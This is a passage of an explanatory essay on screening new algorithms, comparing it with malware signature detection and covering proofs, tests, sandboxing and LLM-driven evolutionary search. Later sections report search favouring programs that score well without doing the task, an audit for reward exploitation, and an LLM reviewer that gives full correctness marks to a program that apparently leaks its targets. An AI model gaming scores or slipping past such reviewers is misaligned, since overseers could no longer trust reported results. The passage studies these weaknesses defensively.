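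Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12, which avoids the common mistake of training on files newer than the test files. It detected 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files. That is impressive for a basic, untuned classifier, but a 1% false alarm rate is too high for many uses. Joyce and colleagues note that malware detection often requires a rate below 0.1%.

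They also collected 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal initially missed. The next table compares the classifier's results on these files with its results on ordinary malware and on 75 malware families absent from the training data. Each test also included 303,000 harmless files.

| Malware in the test | Number of files | Share of the test | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
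| Ordinary | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | not given | 0.90 |
| Missed at first by every product | 6,315 | 2% | 0.954 | 0.57 |

ROC AUC is the measure called AUC in earlier sections. PR AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing would give a score equal to the share of malware in the test.

Part of the fall in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.57 comes from the much smaller share of malware. ROC AUC does not depend on that share, and it implies that the chance of a harmless file outscoring a malicious one rose roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.3% to 4.6%. So the files that had got past the antivirus products were also much harder for the classifier, which was trained on those products' later verdicts.

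The classifier had less difficulty with new families. It scored a PR AUC of 0.90, although these families made up an even smaller share of their test, which makes a high score harder to achieve. Joyce and colleagues still regard this as a clear drop from its performance on familiar malware. The result is encouraging for learned heuristics, but the families were new only in a limited sense. Each had at least ten files in the test period, and antivirus companies had already recognised and named it. Its members may also have shared code or tools with older families.

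All of these figures exclude malware that fewer than five products ever detected. Joyce and colleagues would have labelled a malicious file harmless if no product flagged it even after the wait. The same problem affects any test whose labels come from the kind of tool being tested, including a test of one algorithm screen that takes its labels from another.

### Why signatures work against malware

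Signatures cannot stop the first attack with truly new malware, but they can stop many of the later ones. How much this helps depends on how often attackers reuse their programs. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, the first attack with each program always succeeds, and the resulting signature then stops 95% of later attacks with that program or its variants:

| Different programs | Attacks with each | Attacks stopped |
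|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 86% |
| 500 | 2 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% |

The signatures are equally good in every row. Only the amount of reuse changes.

Real malware looks more like the top of the table. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families, and 12 of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files in their training and test sets. Nearly half of the families had five files or fewer, and together those families made up at most about 1% of the malware with a family name. The true amount of repetition is probably higher, because Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates from each week's files. But 16% of the malware had no family name, and some of it may have been unique.

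Reuse helps the defender only if somebody notices an early attack and obtains a sample, so the first victims provide the information that protects everyone else. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, attacks on a few dozen computers went unnoticed for months, and a signature written afterwards came too late for those victims. But far more attacks followed disclosure, and signatures could stop many of them.

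### Which of these conditions hold for new algorithms

| Condition | Malware | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of old code | very common | common in new implementations, much less so in new designs |
| Labelled samples | millions | few, especially outside cryptography |
| Speed of updates | fast once somebody has a sample | a verdict can take years |
| Adversary | nearly always | sometimes |
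| Clarity of harm | usually clear | often depends on use |
| Cost of one miss | often limited, occasionally very large | ranges from a slow program to years of exposed secrets |

Signatures depend most on reuse. Old algorithms are often reused in new programs, as with the many copies of RC4 still in use, and a screen should do well on those. A new design reuses ideas more than code, and a familiar structure does not show whether the design is secure. In malware, by contrast, a variant of a known harmful program is nearly always harmful, so a match is normally enough to classify it.

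Samples are scarce for algorithms because each new design is a single item until other people start to use it. Even with millions of files, Joyce and colleagues got poorer results where examples were scarce. They trained a classifier to name the family of each malicious file, and it identified 68% of the files correctly, but its score was only 40% when every family counted equally. They attribute the gap mainly to the lack of examples from small families.

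A library of algorithms could distribute a new verdict as quickly as an antivirus company distributes a signature, but reaching the verdict is slower. An analyst can often establish that a file is malicious by running it and watching what it does. A weak cipher still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, so running it may not reveal the weakness. Its users may notice nothing even after an attacker has started to read their messages, so the first victims are much less likely to report a problem that leads to a new library entry. Spyware can also go unnoticed for a long time.

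Cryptography partly makes up for this because researchers attack new designs before anyone depends on them. Castryck and Decru's attack let libraries label SIKE unsafe before NIST had approved it for use. Cryptographers thus expose unsafe designs much as the first victims expose new malware, but with less damage. This requires a published design and enough people who want to break it. A company's secret cipher has neither, and most algorithms outside cryptography lack at least one.

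The meaning of "harmful" is not always clear for malware either. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which could be malware, an ad blocker the user wants, or a trade-off the user has knowingly accepted. Cohen described a virus that would ask permission before compressing files to save space. Still, a malware scanner can usually ignore the user's purpose, because few people want a program that steals their passwords. A screen for algorithms usually has to consider that purpose, because an algorithm such as MD5 is safe for some jobs and unsafe for others.

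A missed attack is often limited to one computer or organisation, although Bilge and Dumitras's largest case affected 1.5 million computers. Replacing an inefficient sorting method takes little effort by comparison. A weak cipher can be much worse, because an attacker who has kept copies of encrypted messages can read them once the cipher is broken. Adding the cipher to the library would prevent further use but would not protect messages already sent.

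These differences suggest that a similarity screen can do for algorithms much of what signatures do for malware, as long as someone else has already found the problem. If 1,000 products adopted a new cipher and a researcher then broke it, a good library entry would help find nearly all of those products. But the screen would have had no verdict to apply when the first product arrived.

### The honest designer

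A screener of new algorithms should miss fewer matches than a malware scanner, because honest designers, unlike malware authors, have no reason to disguise their work. Cryptographers normally publish a specification, working code and test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. They also tend to explain which earlier designs they built on. A screener can use all of this to identify the known parts of a new algorithm.

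The designer's openness also helps reviewers after the match, and malware analysts rarely get such help. If the designer of the altered ChaCha20 described it as "ChaCha20 with XOR in place of addition", the screen might still score it as very similar to ChaCha20, but an expert who read the description would see the problem at once.

An openly described design can still be unsound. An honest designer would have removed any weakness they knew about, so their documents will not mention the ones they missed. Honest people can also make an algorithm hard to recognise without meaning to, for example by describing an old optimisation method in terms of wolves or fireflies.

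Submitters can also have a reason to mislead the screener when the result affects them. A programmer looking for weak ciphers in their own code has no such reason, but a supplier does if it can sell a product only when the product matches an approved algorithm, as in Bin Junaid's example of an auditor checking for ML-KEM. The screener should not rely on the supplier's description in that case, and the problem becomes more like malware detection.

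## Checks that do not depend on resemblance

Some checks work as well on an algorithm unlike anything in the library. A screener can prove that the algorithm meets a specification, test it, run it with restricted permissions or ask experts to look for faults. These checks differ in what they establish and what they assume.

### A case where novelty does not matter

A sorting network sorts a fixed number of values using comparators. Each comparator compares the values at two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The designer fixes the list of comparators in advance, so the list doesn't depend on the data.

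By the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every other sequence. With four inputs there are only 2⁴ = 16 such sequences, and a short program can try them all:

```python
from itertools import product

network = [(0, 1), (2, 3), (0, 2), (1, 3), (1, 2)]

def run(network, values):
    values = list(values)
    for i, j in network:
        if values[i] > values[j]:
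            values[i], values[j] = values[j], values[i]
    return values

print(all(run(network, v) == sorted(v)
          for v in product([0, 1], repeat=4)))      # True
```

If the designer leaves out the last comparator, the network fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010.

To see why the principle holds, suppose that a network sorts some list wrongly and puts a 7 before a 4. Replacing every input above 4 with 1 and every other input with 0 never reverses the order of two values, so the new output is the old output with the same replacements. It has a 1 before a 0, so the network also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones. Any network that can fail on ordinary numbers will therefore fail at least one of the 16 tests.

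The result is the same whether the network came from a textbook, a random search or a language model. However, the principle applies only to networks of comparators. This function passes all 16 tests too:

```python
def fake(values):
    zeros = values.count(0)
    return [0] * zeros + [1] * (len(values) - zeros)
```

A program that is not a list of comparators can sort every input of zeros and ones but fail on other numbers. For example, it might return four ones when given 3, 1, 4 and 2. The tester must therefore confirm that the design is a list of comparators, which is easy to do by reading it. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with 20 inputs needs about a million tests, but one with 64 needs about 18 billion billion, so its designer would have to prove that it works.

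### What each check assumes

A proof can cover every possible input, but only for the properties in the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof can also leave out something important about the real machine. For example, a program that provably computes AES may take slightly longer with some keys than with others, and an attacker who measures the time may be able to work out the key.

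Testing shows how the program behaves on the inputs tried. The tester doesn't need a known algorithm for comparison if the answers are easy to check. Prime factors, for instance, must all be prime and multiply to the original number. The faulty factoring method described earlier, which returns 2 and 4 for 8, would fail this test although it matches the structural pattern for a correct one. Unless the tests cover every case, the tester has to assume that the program behaves similarly on the remaining inputs.

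Running a program with restricted permissions limits the harm it can do, even if nobody understands how it works. The operator can deny it access to files and the network and stop it if it uses too much time or memory. This assumes that the restrictions have no gaps and that the program would need a forbidden action to do harm. The harm from a weak cipher comes from its intended output, so these restrictions do not prevent it.

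Expert reviewers can find problems that nobody thought to cover in a specification or test. When they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, how long they looked and whether they saw the whole design.

### Why a new cipher is harder to check

Tests can't show that a cipher is secure, because security means that no practical attack exists, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing whether the output looks random can expose some bad ciphers, but passing is weak evidence of security. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used random number generator, passes many such tests, yet anyone who sees 624 of its outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones.

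The one-time pad is a provably unbreakable cipher, but every message needs a new random key as long as the message itself. Security proofs for more practical ciphers, where they exist, rest on unproven assumptions. The main evidence for a new cipher's security is therefore that capable people have spent years trying to break it and failed.

Those attempts also show how close the attackers came. Cryptographers often start by attacking a version with fewer rounds. Against AES with a 128-bit key, the attacks that are much faster than trying every key reach only seven of the ten rounds. This margin is reassuring, but a new attack can suddenly destroy confidence in a design, as happened with SIKE.

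### Containing a program that nobody has checked

Language models now write new algorithms through evolutionary search. The model proposes changes to a program, other software runs and scores the result, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. A search can produce hundreds of candidates, with no human designer who can explain any of them. Selecting by score also favours any program that scores well without doing the task.

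One solution is to limit what the generated program can control. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) describes VERA-TN, a design for transport networks, which carry telecommunications traffic between sites. Customers request connections with a certain bandwidth and maximum delay, and the network operator must decide which requests to accept and how to route them.

The generated program makes only two decisions: the order in which to consider the requests and the ranking of the possible routes for each one. It consists of a few permitted operations, such as weighted sums, thresholds and if-then rules. The design includes three safeguards:

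1. **Before the program runs,** software checks that it uses only permitted operations and data, stays within a size limit, and contains no recursion, file access or outside calls.
2. **In a trial run,** the program must give finite, repeatable results on difficult examples without crashing or running out of time.
3. **In use,** a separate, trusted program called the allocator finds the routes, removes any that are too slow, and checks that every link has enough capacity before accepting a request.

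Suppose a link can carry 10 units and already carries 6. Two requests arrive, for 3 and 2 units. The allocator can accept either one, but accepting both would bring the total to 11, so it rejects whichever comes second. The generated program determines which request comes first but cannot overload the link.

Ojaghi and colleagues prove that this holds for any ranking program under four assumptions:

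- No link is overloaded at the start.
- Every route offered to the program is valid and fast enough.
- The allocator accepts a request only if there is enough capacity.
- Each update to the record of used capacity happens as a single, indivisible step.

The proof is that the network starts within its limits and each accepted request keeps it within them, so it never exceeds them. But if the allocator's figures for current traffic were out of date, the network might not start within its limits, and a link could be overloaded.

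The proof also doesn't show that the program makes good choices. If the request for 2 units came from a hospital and the other from a video service, a poor program could still put the video first. The evolved rule achieved the best possible total priority in only 50 of 150 test cases, although its average score was 95.8% of the best possible. Random search with the same budget achieved 95.2%.

Ojaghi and colleagues also ran 24 evolved rules on 64 sets of requests, and all 1,536 runs stayed within the limits on capacity and delay. Given the proof, this is mainly evidence that they wrote the allocator correctly. The tested rules were lists of ten numbers. Ojaghi and colleagues have specified but not built the version that uses a language model, so the first two safeguards remain untested on generated programs.

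### Reading the winning programs

Containment is less useful when the generated algorithm's output is what matters. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which train software by trial and error. They ran 26 searches, each for one algorithm on one task, such as making a simulated robot walk. In every search, the winning version beat the original algorithm's average score.

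Li and colleagues then read all 26 winning programs and reported finding none that gained their scores by exploiting the reward, broke the rules of the evaluation or changed settings outside the parts open to editing. Software also reloaded each winner, confirmed that its parts were present and checked that it had not silently fallen back on the original code.

This is useful evidence, but Li and colleagues were auditing their own results. The appendix they cite for the audit's criteria and outcomes describes how the winning programs work but doesn't give the criteria, so another team could not easily repeat the audit or judge how strict it was.

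Reading the code did reveal several things that the scores had hidden:

- **Code that never runs.** All four winners based on DQN, one of the three algorithms, contained unused code. In three of them, the language model's comments presented a change in that unused code as the main improvement.
- **A reversed sign.** One winner based on PPO, another of the algorithms, penalised random behaviour where the standard version encourages it. It still beat the original by 84%.
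- **Unchanged parts.** In one winner with a gain of only 1.4%, three of the five editable parts were essentially the same as in the original. Li and colleagues concluded that the search had explored too little, and a search from a stronger starting program gained 27%.

The unused code is also a problem for similarity screening. It would run only if the training program supplied certain inputs, which it never does. A tool that examined the algorithm without the training program could not tell that the code was unused, so it might match the algorithm to a library entry based on steps that never run. A tool that relied on the comments would make the same mistake.

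Repeating the training also showed that a winning program could be unreliable. On a task in which a robot arm picks up and moves an object, the winner scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random starting values. Its average was 141 times the original's, but it learned the task in only one run. High scores can also be partly luck when a search picks the best of many candidates. When Li and colleagues retested the nine winners based on DQN and PPO, seven scored slightly lower than they had during the search.

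### A language model as the reviewer

People can read 26 programs, but a large search needs a faster check. *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to review every candidate. The model receives the code, the test results and information about the programs the candidate was derived from, and rates correctness and originality out of 5. The software normally combines two candidates into a new program only if both pass on both ratings and score above the median. It revises most of the others to correct them or make them more original.

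In one experiment, the software evolved optimizers, the rules that adjust a neural network during training. Mroueh and colleagues examined 464 candidates from eight runs. The new optimizer with the lowest error, 0.3879, got 3 for correctness and failed the review. It used a running average that starts too low, and the reviewer judged its correction for this to be wrong. The best new optimizer that passed the review had an error of 0.4261. Only three candidates failed every performance test, so those tests alone would have rejected very few.

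The originality rating compares a candidate with known methods and penalizes it for resembling them. In another experiment, a candidate that fixed a real bug in an earlier optimizer got 3 for originality and did not pass. A safety screen should not penalize resemblance this way, because users may need a repaired version of a known algorithm.

The reviewer's judgments also depend on its instructions. Runs with short instructions produced an average of 17.5 new optimizers that passed review, while runs with more detailed instructions produced 9.25. Some of the difference may come from the instructions for other parts of the system, which also changed. Mroueh and colleagues describe the judgments of novelty as "only weakly grounded" because the reviewer relies on the model's memory, and they suggest giving it a searchable database of earlier work.

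One result suggests that the correctness rating needs checking too. The software evolved part of a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The selected program had an error of 0.00733 on text held back from training, compared with 1.69 for the best program in a parallel run. The reviewer gave the selected program 5 for correctness, and Mroueh and colleagues present it as a breakthrough. But an error that low means the model typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 99.3%, which is hard to believe for unseen text. The evolved part may have given the model access to the characters it was supposed to predict.

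A simple test could detect such a leak. Changing the 200th character of a passage should not affect any prediction for the first 199. If it does, the program is using information from later in the text. Like the test of a sorting network, this test works for any design and doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

### Using similarity to sort the queue

Since full checks are expensive, a screener could use similarity only to decide which algorithms need them. Known algorithms would get a quick confirmation and unmatched ones the full set of checks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 submissions match a library entry, a confirmation takes one hour and a full check takes 40. Suppose also that 20 submissions are unsafe new designs, that four of them falsely match a safe entry and pass the quick confirmation, and that a full check catches 75% of unsafe designs:

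| Policy | Hours of work | Unsafe new designs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks for everything | 40,000 | 5 of 20 |
| Full checks for unmatched items only | 8,800 | 8 of 20 |

Sorting the queue saves 78% of the work but misses three more unsafe designs. Improving the full checks would not help with the four false matches, because those designs never get a full check. A false match to an unsafe entry is usually less serious, since the designer can object and ask for one.

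Some evolutionary searches already use similarity to direct effort. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) groups candidate programs by a written description of each one's strategy, because different programs can carry out the same idea. It then steers the search away from groups that have stopped improving. About a fifth of the time, it ignores the groups and searches in the ordinary way, which limits the damage if the grouping is misleading.

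A screener could similarly send a random sample of matched items for full checks. This would reveal a common kind of false match but often miss a rare one. In the example above, checking 5% of the matched items would take about 1,560 extra hours and have a 19% chance of including at least one of the four unsafe designs.

The quick confirmation would be more useful if it tested whether the algorithm is the one it matched. If a program matches ChaCha20, the screener can run it on randomly chosen inputs and compare its outputs with those of a trusted version. The altered ChaCha20 with XOR in place of addition would fail almost immediately, however similar its code looked. A program that passed could still misuse the cipher, so the screener would also need to check how the program uses it.

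Comparing outputs can confirm a match only when the library entry describes a specific algorithm. If a new cipher merely belongs to the same class as a safe one, their outputs need not agree, so the new cipher should get the full checks.

The screener can also shorten the queue by running a shorter version of the full check first. Li and colleagues gave about 230 candidates per search a short training run, gave about 18 of them a longer one, and fully trained only five. This took about 87 hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 1,330 to fully train every candidate. But a short run can eliminate algorithms that start slowly and do well later. For a cipher, an attack on a version with fewer rounds plays a similar role. If the attack succeeds on nearly the full number of rounds, the screener can reject the design without waiting years for someone to break the full cipher.
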